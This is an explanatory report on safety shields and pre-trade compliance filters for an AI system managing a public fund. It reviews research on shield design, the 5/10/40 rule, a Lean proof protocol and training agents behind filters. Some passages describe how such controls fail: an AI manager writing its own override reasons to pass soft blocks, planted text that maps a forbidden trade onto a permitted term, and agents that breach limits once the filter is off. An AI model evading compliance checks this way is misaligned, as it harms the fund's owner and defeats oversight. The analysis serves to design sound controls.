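The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. Brorholt and colleagues built a simulated environment called "crossroads" to illustrate deferred risk. An agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but can lead to an unsafe state. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. Looking ahead 6 steps was no worse than looking ahead 75. At 100 steps, the unsafe share fell to zero, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

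In another environment, where an agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the unsafe share fell gradually as the lookahead grew, from 47.1% with 6 steps to 13.2% with 50 and 4.0% with 100. This suggests that a shield for a fund should look ahead at least as long as the fund's slowest asset takes to sell. A one-month lookahead would be too short for a private loan that takes two years to sell.

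### What the guarantee depends on

A worst-case shield's guarantee holds only while the environment stays within the conditions its model covers. Suppose the fund's model includes withdrawals but not falls in market prices. The fund holds 8 illiquid units, the owner withdraws 20 units, and the remaining 72 liquid units then lose 10% of their value. The fund now has 64.8 liquid units and 8 illiquid ones, so its illiquid share is 11.0%, which breaches the cap even though every order passed the shield. A model that included the price fall would have set the ceiling at about 7.3 illiquid units. Leaving out price falls would be a serious mistake for a public fund, because governments are more likely to need the money in bad years.

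In the original design, the shield becomes lenient when events contradict its model. Alshiekh and colleagues count these cases as wins for the system because it only has to behave correctly in environments that fit the abstraction. In the water-tank example, they merge them all into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. Because the shield allows every action that leads to a win, it allows every action from then on. If the owner withdrew 25% from a fund whose model stopped at 20%, a shield built this way would stop restricting illiquid purchases just as 8 units became 10.7% of the fund. It would be safer to treat the contradiction as an alarm and block these purchases until someone corrects the model.

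The fund also has to start inside the winning region. If it already holds 9 illiquid units when it installs a shield with a ceiling of 8, it has no guarantee until it sells one. The shield also needs accurate information about the fund's state. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates what the agent observes into the states of the model, so a mislabelled private loan would cause errors in a shield as easily as in a simpler filter.

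A change of rules can also put the fund outside the winning region, for example if the owner bans a company whose shares the fund already holds. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a similar problem, in which robots discover obstacles as they move. The method computes a separate shield for each possible rule in advance. When several rules apply at once, it allows only actions that all the relevant shields allow. This leaves some states with no allowed action, so the method removes those states and any actions that could lead to them, then repeats the check.

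For 20 rules that can each be on or off, this takes 20 shields instead of one for each of more than a million combinations. In the robot tests, adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, while computing a new one from scratch was up to five times slower. The robots treated everything beyond the range of their sensors as unsafe, to avoid entering a place that a new rule would make unsafe. A fund could do something similar by refusing to buy companies under review for the banned list, although it would lose returns on those the owner eventually cleared.

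### When the model is unknown

A fund rarely knows the exact probability of a large withdrawal. It can build the shield on an estimate from past data, but if the estimate is too low, the shield will be too permissive.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a range for each unknown probability instead of a single estimate. The ranges come from a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, and the shield calculates risk from the worst values in them. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the risk of a breach stays within the stated limit. In the experiments, the ranges were wide enough for this guarantee to hold with 95% confidence.

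The experiments compared robust shields with shields based on single estimates in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pac-Man, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, while the single-estimate shields often missed it with small and moderate samples. The robust shields were overcautious when data was scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that the method could not build a shield. The evidence on safety is limited because each test used three random seeds and measured safety over 15 episodes.

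A fund would have far less data than this. If the owner has not made a 20% withdrawal in any of the last 40 quarters, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of one in a given quarter is still 0 to 8.8%. Bringing the upper end below 1% would take 92 years without such a withdrawal, and would also assume that the probability never changed, which is unlikely across several governments.

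A public fund's owner makes the withdrawals itself, so it can make the model's main assumption true, which isn't possible in most environments. A law or fiscal rule that capped withdrawals at 20% a year would do this for as long as the owner obeyed it. Such a cap is probably a better basis for a shield than any estimate from the fund's own history.

Data also can't prove that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designers know every possible transition in advance or that no possible transition has a probability below a known minimum. Either way, people still have to supply part of the model.

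Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the designers know which transitions are possible, but their adaptive shield estimates the probabilities while the agent is learning. Suppose the data so far puts the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. As data accumulates, the range narrows and the shield can block fewer safe actions.

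A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield forbids it. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a fund could not let its manager ignore the banned list that often.

The team tested the method in five simulated environments, repeating each run 100 times. With the standard settings and a risk threshold of 5%, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft-avoidance task, about 4% in three other tasks and none in the crossroads task. Updating the shield more often did not always help. In the aircraft task, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe when the shield changed every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when it changed every 2,000. The agent can find a mediocre route early and collect most of its data there. That route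 then looks safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield keeps the agent on it.

The PROSH method (Hamel-De le Court et al., 2025) needs no model of the environment. It learns to estimate the future cost of each action, and it learns a backup policy that tries to keep cost as low as possible. If the agent's proposed action would exceed its remaining cost budget, the shield chooses randomly between the proposal and the backup action, for example with probabilities of 70% and 30%. This works for continuous actions, but it controls only the expected cost, so a particular action can still be unsafe.

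The guarantee depends on how accurate the cost estimate is:

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the largest error in the estimate and γ is the discount factor for future costs. If each day in breach costs 1 and γ is 0.99, an error of only 0.01 allows an expected cost of 2 above the budget. In tests on six simulated robot tasks, PROSH kept within its cost limit throughout training on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved circling an area. It was less reliable on two tasks that involved reaching a goal around hazards, where its average cost was near the limit and some runs exceeded it.

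A fund's current state may also be uncertain. For example, if it values a private company only twice a year, its illiquid share could be anywhere from 7.6% to 8.4%. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build shields for this situation in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. The shield keeps track of every state the system could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. With a ceiling of 8%, it would block any further illiquid purchase by this fund. The guarantee fails if the model's set of possible transitions is wrong.

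Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Carr and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the environment into overlapping parts, computing a shield for each, and allowing only the actions that every shield allows. In a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. With 401 states, computing a single shield for the whole maze exceeded the time limit, while the divided version took 1,605 seconds.

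None of these experiments involved a portfolio, and a model that recorded every holding of a large fund would have far more than 401 states. Enforcing the illiquid cap requires much less detail. Since a higher illiquid share is always closer to a breach, the shield can test only the highest possible value, which here is 8.4%.

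## How does an asset manager's pre-trade compliance system work?

An asset manager's pre-trade compliance system is simpler than a shield. It calculates what the fund would own if one proposed order went through, checks that portfolio against a list of rules, and releases or blocks the order. It doesn't model future withdrawals, so it can enforce the shield's ceiling of 8 illiquid units only if compliance staff enter that number as a rule. But it can apply many kinds of rules to a portfolio with thousands of holdings.

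### One order from proposal to release

Suppose the AI system proposes to buy 1.2 units of bonds issued by a subsidiary of company A. The fund already holds 6 units of A's shares and 2 units of A's own bonds. It also has two unfilled orders, one to buy 1 more unit of A's shares and one to sell 0.5 units of A's bonds.

The proposal first enters the order management system, the program that tracks each order through to settlement. The order contains little more than a security's identifier, a quantity and perhaps a price limit. The system searches a database of securities for everything else needed to apply the rules, such as the issuer's parent company and whether a bond counts as liquid.

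Next, the system simulates the portfolio after the trade. The existing holdings, both unfilled orders and the new order come to 9.7 units, which is within the cap of 10. But if both purchases go through and the sale doesn't, the fund will own 10.2 units. A cautious system therefore counts unfilled purchases and ignores unfilled sales.

A rule engine then tests the simulated portfolio against every rule that applies to the fund. The order would bring the total to 10.2 units, which breaks the issuer cap and would normally trigger a hard block, which the trader can't override. The AI system can cancel the order or resubmit it for 1 unit, which brings the total to exactly 10.

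The smaller order may still trigger a soft block, a warning that the trader can override. If the fund has set a warning level of 9.5 units, the order waits until someone confirms it and enters a reason, such as "cancelling the share purchase today". The system stores the reason with the person's name, the time and the figures. Compliance staff can then check whether the trader cancelled the purchase.

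Soft blocks are useful when the data may be wrong or the rule calls for judgment, but they only work if someone reads the warnings. In 2022 a Citigroup trader dismissed a long list of warnings on an order far larger than intended. An AI manager that could write its own override reasons would also get past a soft block, so the fund would have to send each warning to a person or use a hard block.

Once the order passes, the system releases it to the trading desk. In Markets Media's *Got Compliance?* (2014), Tom Driscoll of Charles River Development, which sells such systems, said the check typically happens before the order reaches the desk, and often before anyone has chosen where to trade. He added that large block trades can raise compliance problems that become evident only during placement and execution. For example, an order that would bring A's securities to 9.9% of the fund can pass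 in the morning but leave them at about 10.3% if their price rises 4% before the desk finishes buying.

Research on AI traders often gives little detail about this stage. Only 47 of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined as their main evidence reported how an order turned into a trade.

The last check covers the fund's actual holdings and usually runs overnight, using confirmed trades and closing prices. According to Markets Media, catching a breach this late can mean undoing trades, paying fines and repairing a damaged reputation.

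### Where the rules come from

Some of the rules come from law. UCITS are the standard type of European fund for the general public, and Article 52 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/65/EC* (2009), known as the UCITS Directive, sets numerical limits on what they may hold.

Other laws require a manager to have procedures. Rule 206(4)-7 under the US Investment Advisers Act, which PocketLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices* reproduces, bars registered advisers from advising clients without written policies "reasonably designed to prevent violation" of the Act. The adviser must also review the policies at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Rule 38a-1 under the Investment Company Act places a similar duty on US mutual funds.

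Rule 206(4)-7 sets a standard for the adviser's procedures and doesn't mention pre-trade software. An adviser with no written policies therefore violates the rule even if no client's portfolio ever breaks a limit. A single breach of a limit also doesn't prove that the procedures were badly designed.

A large public fund usually gets its most important limits from its owner. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, has several layers of rules, which the Supervisory Council of Norges Bank, the country's central bank, describes in its *Report for 2025* (2026). The Ministry of Finance issues the mandate. The bank's Executive Board adopts a more detailed framework, and the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management, the division that runs the fund, sets guidelines for investment management.

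The lower layers can add house limits that are stricter than the mandate's or cover things the mandate doesn't. For example, the Executive Board limits how far the fund should expect to fall behind its benchmark index in extreme conditions. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* lists this limit as 3.75 percentage points and the actual figure at the end of 2025 as 1.01.

The Norwegian mandate also requires Norges Bank to approve every financial instrument, market and government bond issuer, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Approval of financial instruments, markets and bond issuers* (2025). A filter can enforce this by blocking anything not on the approved list. If a manager might find an unfamiliar asset, an approved list is safer than a list of bans because the filter blocks the asset until someone has reviewed it.

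Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines*, an independent Council on Ethics recommends which companies to exclude from Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, Norges Bank's Executive Board decides, and the bank publishes the decisions. In November 2025, the ministry introduced temporary rules while a committee reviews the framework. Under these *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global*, the council informs the bank about companies where the bank might use its influence as an owner. A compliance system needs the current exclusion list under either set of rules.

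The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in February 2026 that this fund has used language models since 2025 to screen companies on the day they enter its equity portfolio, searching public information for risks such as forced labour and corruption. Checking an order against a list is a separate task that needs no language model.

A policy from Norges Bank Investment Management (2017) makes portfolio managers the first line of control, responsible for keeping to the restrictions in their mandates. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, and internal audit the third. Norges Bank's Supervisory Council oversees the arrangement and reports to parliament.

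### The 5/10/40 rule

Some limits depend on several holdings at once. *Article 52*, from the rulebook of ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, caps a UCITS fund's investment in any one issuer's securities at 5% of its assets. EU countries may raise the cap to 10%, but then the holdings above 5% must total no more than 40% of the fund. Fund managers call this the 5/10/40 rule.

Suppose a UCITS fund has 7% in each of five issuers, or 35% in total, and 4.9% in a sixth. No other holding is above 5%. The table shows what happens if the fund uses cash to buy more of the sixth.

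| Order | Sixth holding afterwards | Total of holdings above 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.1% | 5.0% | 35.0% | Pass |
| Buy 0.6% | 5.5% | 40.5% | Block |
| Buy 0.6% after selling 0.5% of a 7% holding | 5.5% | 40.0% | Pass |
| Buy 0.6% after selling 2% of a 7% holding | 5.5% | 33.5% | Pass |

The second order breaks the rule even though no issuer is near 10%. Once the sixth holding passes 5%, the whole holding counts toward the total, so a purchase of 0.6% adds 5.5 percentage points. A system that tested only the issuer in the order against the 10% cap would miss the breach. The results in the last two rows depend on completing the sale before the purchase, because the total would reach 40.5% if the fund bought first.

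The system also has to know which companies belong to the same group, because Article 52 treats them as one issuer if they share consolidated accounts. Suppose the fund holds 3% in each of two companies instead of the 4.9% in one. Neither holding counts toward the 40% limit if the companies are unrelated, but if they belong to the same group, they count as one 6% holding and bring the total to 41%.

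Article 52 lets EU countries allow up to 35% in securities that a government issues or guarantees, and up to 25% in certain covered bonds, which are bank bonds backed by a pool of assets. Neither kind counts toward the 40% total. The article also sets a combined limit of 20% on a fund's exposure to one institution through its securities, deposits and derivatives that don't go through a clearing house. A fund with 8% in a bank's shares, 9% on deposit there and 4% at risk in such derivatives would meet each separate limit but break the combined one, at 21%.

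### Breaches that no order causes

A fund can also easily break the 5/10/40 rule without trading. If the sixth holding rises 5% in price, it goes from 4.9% to 5.13% of the fund. The fund is now slightly larger, so the other five holdings shrink to just under 7% each, and the six total 40.05%, above the 40% limit.

European fund law treats this passive breach differently from a forbidden purchase. When a fund exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control, it must make correcting the breach a priority when it sells assets, taking due account of its investors' interests. The same applies when a fund exceeds a limit by exercising subscription rights, which let existing shareholders buy new shares. The law sets no fixed deadline, so a fund that wants its system to enforce one has to choose it.

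Regulators can treat active breaches, which are caused by a fund's own trades, differently from passive ones. Luxembourg's regulator, CSSF (2024), requires funds to notify it of certain active breaches, and further guidance from CSSF (2024) covers how to calculate compensation for them. Under ESMA's guidelines on fund names, a temporary departure from a fund's exclusions counts as passive only if the manager did not choose it deliberately (Mondaq, *Harmonising ESG and Sustainable Fund Names Across the EU*).

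Fixing a passive breach quickly can be expensive. In the earlier example, a withdrawal left the fund with 9 illiquid units out of 80, or 11.25%. To get back to 10%, it has to sell about 1 unit. If the discount is 15% for a quick sale and 3% after a six-month search for buyers, selling quickly costs an extra 0.12 units. The owner may prefer to wait, as long as the fund buys no more illiquid assets in the meantime.

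A badly written rule could prevent the cure. Suppose the fund finds a buyer for half a unit, which would reduce its illiquid share to 10.6%. A rule that blocks every order that leaves the fund above 10% would stop this sale. The system should instead release an order if

share after ≤ 10%, or share after < share before

where "share" is the fund's illiquid share. This allows sales that reduce the excess and still blocks purchases that increase it.

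### How often Norway's fund breaks its mandate

The Norwegian fund recorded no material breach of its mandate in 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. It recorded 178 "unwanted incidents" of all kinds, up from 175 the year before, and classed nine as significant, including one in which an external manager broke its own mandate. The estimated financial impact of all 178 incidents was 142 million kroner, less than 0.001% of the fund's year-end value of 21,268 billion kroner.

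This is a good record, but it doesn't show how well the order checks work. The figures don't include blocked orders, so the record may be good because the portfolio managers proposed few orders that broke the rules. The count also covers only "material" breaches, and a small one that staff corrected the next day might not be counted.

The fund was also well below most of the mandate's limits. Unlisted real estate made up 1.8% of the fund, against a limit of 7%. Bonds rated below BBB- made up 1.0% of fixed-income investments, against a limit of 5%. The fund was closest to its ownership limit, which is 10% of the voting shares in any listed company outside real estate. Its largest such holding was 9.7%. If that company bought back and cancelled just over 3% of its voting shares, and the fund sold none, the fund would exceed 10% without placing an order.

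Norges Bank's Supervisory Council reported one material breach for 2023. It concerned an error in calculating the currency distribution of the bond benchmark, the index the ministry measures the fund's bonds against. An order check that used the same faulty benchmark would miss such an error.

### Turning a written rule into code

A programmer has to interpret a limit such as "at most 10% in illiquid assets" before entering it into a rule engine. Suppose a fund has net assets of 100 units and has borrowed 5, so its gross assets are 105. It holds 9.6 units of private loans and property and 0.7 units of shares that rarely trade. It has also promised 1 unit to a private equity fund that hasn't asked for the money yet. The fund may pass or fail depending on whether the programmer uses net or gross assets, and whether the shares and the promised money count as illiquid.

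| What counts as illiquid | Share of net assets | Share of gross assets |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and property | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Loans, property and rarely traded shares | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| All of these and the promised money | 11.3% | 10.8% |

Three of the six readings put the fund in breach. Someone has to choose one of the six, and the owner is better placed to do that than a programmer. The code also needs a source for each figure, a rule for missing data, and the exception for orders that reduce an existing excess.

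Compliance staff can then test the rule on portfolios where they already know the right answer. For the 5/10/40 rule, the tests should include a holding of exactly 5%, a total of exactly 40%, and two companies from the same group. Testing the code won't catch every mistake in the data. Western Asset, a US bond manager, bought a security for retirement accounts that weren't allowed to hold it after its system recorded the security as the wrong type.

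A language model could do much of the drafting. It could also look for ambiguities by translating the same rule several times and comparing the results on test portfolios. If one version gives 9.6% and another 10.3%, the compliance officer can ask the owner which calculation was intended. Agreement between versions is less informative, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

### Requiring a proof for every order

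*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes going further with a "Lean-Agent Protocol", under which an AI agent can't execute a trade until a computer has checked a proof that the trade satisfies the firm's rules. The protocol uses Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so the firm doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

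The protocol has two phases:

1. Before trading starts, compliance officers write their rules in English. Aristotle, an AI system that the company Harmonic built to prove theorems, translates the rules into Lean. If Lean reports an error, Aristotle revises its translation until Lean accepts it.
2. During trading, a separate program intercepts each order and adds current data, such as the firm's available capital. It turns the claim that the order satisfies the rules into a formal statement. The order goes ahead if the kernel verifies a proof of that statement. Otherwise, the system blocks the order and logs the reason.

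One of Rashie's sample rules forbids trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Suppose an agent wants to buy 50,000 shares at $240 each, for $12 million. If the firm has $150 million of available capital, the limit is $15 million and Lean can prove that the order complies. If it has $100 million, the limit is $10 million, so no proof exists and the system blocks the order.

Rashie compares the protocol with two products that check the output of language models, NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. NeMo Guardrails relies partly on a language model's judgment, which can change with the wording of a request. Guardrails AI mainly checks that output has the right format. The protocol is better suited than either to enforcing a numerical limit. But for a simple cap, a proof adds little, because an asset manager's ordinary rule engine can also compare $12 million with $15 million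 and get the same answer every time.

The main objection is that a proof only shows that an order satisfies the rule as written in Lean. Suppose Aristotle mistranslates the last part of the 5/10/40 rule as "no holding above 5% may exceed 40%". This is valid Lean, but it blocks nothing that the 10% cap doesn't already block. A fund could put 9% in each of ten issuers, 90% in total, and the kernel would correctly verify that every order satisfied the mistranslated rule.

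Rashie argues that Lean's error messages let Aristotle correct its own mistakes. For example, in its mathematical work, Aristotle sometimes confuses strictly decreasing sequences, where every term is smaller than the last, with weakly decreasing ones, where terms can also be equal. Lean rejects a proof that depends on this confusion. This works when the statement to be proved is already correct, but if the only source is what a compliance officer wrote in English, Lean has nothing to check the translation against.

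Rashie acknowledges that translation is the protocol's main vulnerability, and that an attacker could exploit it by planting text that leads the model to map a forbidden action onto a permitted term. To defend against this, the paper suggests using a fixed table to link financial terms to Lean symbols and stripping outside text before translation. Rashie also plans an initial trial in which the system checks trades after they have happened, so that the firm can compare the system's decisions with those of human reviewers and measure the error rate. This is a sensible first step, but the paper reports no results from such a trial, so its conclusion that firms would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" is unjustified.

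The protocol's secure sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, would not contain the damage from a mistranslated rule either. Rashie writes that a malicious proof would stay trapped inside the sandbox. A sandbox can stop harmful code from reaching the firm's other computers, but a successful proof releases an order to the market, and the harm from a bad order happens there.

The paper's evidence on speed is also indirect. It cites an average of 5 microseconds per check for Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions, whose developers test its software against a model written in Lean. But Cedar decides questions such as whether a user may open a file, which is a different task from proving that a portfolio with thousands of holdings satisfies a mandate. Still, a fund that takes hours to complete an order could tolerate a much slower check.

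Proofs may be more useful for checking the rule engine than for checking each order. Amazon used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding access in Cedar always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the system reads them in. A fund could try to prove that no combination of its rules ever releases a purchase of a banned company, or that an approved set of orders keeps the fund within its limits even if the desk completes only some of them. Either proof would cover every combination, including those no compliance officer had thought to test.

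## What does an outside filter cost, and how does it compare with learned restraint?

A filter can be expensive when the optimizer proposing the trades doesn't account for the limit. Suppose the fund may sell shares short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. The AI system forecasts that issuer A will do better than a close competitor, issuer B, so it proposes owning 18 units of A's shares and shorting 12 units of B's. The fund's net position in the industry is +6 units. If the whole industry falls, the short position makes up for most of the loss on A.

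The issuer cap covers only shares that the fund owns, so the filter cuts A to 10 units and leaves the short position at 12, for a net position of −2. If both shares rise by 10%, the fund loses 0.2 units, whereas the proposed portfolio would have gained 0.6. The new portfolio complies with the mandate, but the filter has undone the hedge and left the fund with a bet against the industry that the AI system did not propose.

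Only part of this damage comes from the cap itself. Suppose the system maximizes expected return minus a charge for variance (a measure of how widely returns swing), the two shares are equally volatile, and the correlation ρ between their returns is 0.9. If the fund holds a units more of A and b units more of B than the system's ideal portfolio, the objective falls in proportion to

a² + 2ρab + b²

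The table applies this formula to five outcomes.

| Outcome | Issuer A | Issuer B | Net position | Loss in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal goes through | 18 | −12 | +6 | 0 |
| Filter cuts A alone | 10 | −12 | −2 | 64 |
| Filter rejects both orders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| Filter shrinks both orders in proportion | 10 | −6.7 | +3.3 | 16 |
| Optimizer plans with the cap | 10 | −4.8 | +5.2 | 12 |

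An optimizer given the cap as a constraint also holds 10 units of A, but it reduces the short position to 4.8 because a smaller holding needs less hedging. The cap itself accounts for its loss of 12, and the other 52 comes from imposing the cap on a system that chose its positions without accounting for it.

Projection onto the nearest compliant portfolio doesn't solve this if the filter measures distance by the plain sum of squared differences, because the smallest change is to cut only A. A filter using the formula above would arrive at 4.8, but it would need estimates of volatility and correlation. If those came from the optimizer, an error in them would affect both the optimizer and the filter. Shrinking the orders in proportion works nearly as well here, and the only extra information the filter needs is that the two orders belong together.

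A firm therefore has good reason to put the same cap in both the optimizer and the filter. Including it in the optimizer protects the return, because the system can plan the rest of the portfolio around it. The filter then protects the owner if the optimizer's copy is wrong, out of date or only partly learned. Staff also learn more from blocked orders when the optimizer includes the cap. Blocks are routine without it, but an optimizer that includes it should not propose 18 units, so a block suggests a fault in its data or in its interpretation of the mandate.

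The two copies can differ. A fund might give the optimizer a cap of 9.5 and the filter a cap of 10, so that the filter doesn't block a trade because of a small price rise during trading. But someone has to update both when the mandate changes. If the owner lowers the cap to 8 and only the filter gets the new number, the optimizer will again plan hedges for a position it can't have.

### Training with the filter in place

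A programmer can't write the cap directly into a learned policy, but the policy can learn about the filter by training with it on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of this training on drones. In their simulation, a drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, within position limits 5% too small for the full figure. The highest possible score was 250.

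A policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with the filter added. A policy trained behind the filter, with a penalty that grew with the size of each correction, scored 214.1. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of the 22 lost points. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the limits themselves, since the unfiltered policy could break them.

Training behind the filter also made the drone's flight smoother, more than halving the rate at which its controls changed. A policy trained without the filter can push against a limit repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. In a fund, chattering might mean buying a little more of issuer A every time a price fall left room under the cap, and paying trading costs on each purchase.

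However, a simpler method did almost as well. A policy trained without the filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, scored 210.3 once the filter was applied. Scores varied by about 14 points around each average, so this is hardly different from 214.1. On a real drone, the uninformed policy scored 263.5 out of 375, the best policy trained behind the filter scored 316.1, and one trained with a penalty scored 311.7. Most of the benefit may come from giving the optimizer information about the limit, whether through a penalty or the filter.

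Filters can also speed up learning, because the agent spends less time exploring states it will never be allowed to reach. Alshiekh and colleagues add that when the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield finds them all unsafe, the agent can learn in one step from every action on the list and from the action the shield takes instead.

In the drone simulation, policies with filtered actions and safe starting positions passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer training steps than the standard method. The complete method broke the limits on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for the standard method. But each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so the total computing time would have roughly doubled. A fund might still accept the longer computing time in return for fewer training steps, since computing time is easier to buy than market history.

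Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give reasons to distrust comparisons of this kind. When they tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning, they found that some had given only the safe agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. In the drone study, the policies that learned quickly had safer starting positions during training, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that this alone made learning significantly faster. All the policies had the same starting positions in the final test, so their scores can be compared more reliably than their learning speeds.

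### Masking, replacing or projecting an action

Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways of keeping a learning agent within its limits. Masking restricts the agent's choices in advance, as a preemptive shield does. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for one that need not resemble it, which can be a random choice from all the safe actions or a fixed fallback such as not trading.

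Masking and random replacement require the filter to work out every safe action. A fallback requires only one action known to be safe, so it may be the only option when there is no time to work out all the safe actions. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for order sizes but may not exist for a choice between unrelated options, such as which outside manager to hire.

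The team tested these methods with five learning algorithms on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone. Every method kept the agent safe. Replacement performed best on average, despite being comparatively simple to build. Penalizing the agent each time the filter intervened improved the results further.

Hamilton and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated spacecraft docking. Filters that switched to a backup controller at the last moment produced better agents than filters that made small corrections earlier. The team thinks this is because late intervention leaves the agent freer to explore, so it collects more varied data.

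These findings concern how well an agent learns, and they don't settle what a fund should do with a forbidden order. A random replacement could sell all of the fund's shares in A. Even "don't trade" can do harm if the filter applies it to A but lets the short sale of B through. Unlike a drone, a fund can usually wait, so its filter can return the whole set of orders with a reason and let the AI system propose another.

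### Agents that come to depend on the filter

An agent trained behind a filter can learn to rely on it to enforce the limit. Suppose a fund may hold at most 10 units of issuer A and already owns 8. The agent orders 5 more, the filter cuts the order to 2, and the fund makes a profit. If the training program credits that profit to the order for 5, training gives the agent no incentive to order less. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe choices can then become part of the best policy, since the shield always turns them into safe ones. The training program can instead penalize the order for 5, which discourages such orders but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid them. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under both methods.

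Hamilton and colleagues measured how often this dependence arises. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using two learning algorithms, four kinds of filter and ten random seeds for each setup. Some agents received a penalty whenever the filter intervened. They then tested each finished policy 100 times, both with and without the filter. The table shows average success rates for one algorithm, PPO, and one kind of filter, which simulates a backup controller and switches to it when the agent's action would be unsafe.

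| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents depended on the filter most clearly in two-dimensional docking. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target, so an agent could succeed by flying too fast and letting the filter slow it down. The penalty narrowed the gap between performance with and without the filter but didn't close it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about as well without the filter as with it.

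Whether an agent became dependent on the filter varied with the random seed, even among agents trained the same way. A fund therefore can't rule out dependence by choosing a good training method. It has to test the particular policy it plans to use.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a penalty for violations and no filter was the most effective method, but they judged effectiveness by how well agents performed without a filter. A fund that always keeps its filter on would care more about success with the filter. By that measure, agents that depended on the filter did better in two-dimensional docking, succeeding 92% of the time, compared with 73% for agents trained with the penalty.

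The gap was even larger in the drone experiment, where the policy scored 214.1 with its filter and 31.2 without it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the penalty for corrections ten times larger, the policy scored 210.7 both with and without the filter, but it still broke the limits when unfiltered.

An AI system's reliance on the filter is dangerous only if the filter fails or orders can bypass it. A fund should therefore stop sending orders whenever its filter is down. It can also measure this reliance by switching the filter off in a simulated market and counting the resulting breaches.

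### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not lower the best return an agent can eventually reach without ever breaking its limits. The limits themselves can still reduce returns.

The proof requires what they call a perfect filter. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter executes an action φ(s, a) with two properties:

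- φ(s, a) is always safe.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

An action is safe if it keeps the system inside the winning region, as with the worst-case shields described earlier. Let V*(s) be the highest return that any policy can expect from state s without ever breaking the limit. If training behind the filter produces a policy within ε of the best one possible there, the actions that the filter lets through have an expected return of

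V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

The filter passes safe actions unchanged, so the agent can still follow the best safe policy. Every executed action is safe, so no policy can earn more behind the filter than the best safe policy does. The highest attainable return is therefore the same in both cases, and ε shrinks toward zero as training improves.

This is consistent with the broken hedge example, because the optimizer there had planned without the filter. If it trained behind the filter, it would learn that ordering 18 units of A yields only 10, and that a short position of 4.8 then scores better than one of 12. But training would not discourage it from ordering 18, since an order for 10 has the same result. If the filter later failed, the fund would own 18 units of A against a short position of 4.8, for a net position of +13.2 instead of +5.2. This is why the theorem requires the same filter to stay in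 place after training.

A fund would struggle to meet some of the other conditions, such as having a filter no stricter than necessary. In the earlier example, a shield that assumed overly large withdrawals capped illiquid assets at 8 units when 9.5 would have been safe. If illiquid assets earn 2% a year more than liquid ones, the missing 1.5 units cost the fund 0.03 units a year.

The theorem also assumes that the filter and the odds of each outcome stay fixed, but markets and banned lists change. After the owner bans another company, the filter stops the AI system from investing in it, but the rest of the portfolio may no longer be the best choice. Even if the system trains on many different lists, the theorem gives no upper bound on how long it would take to learn to follow them.

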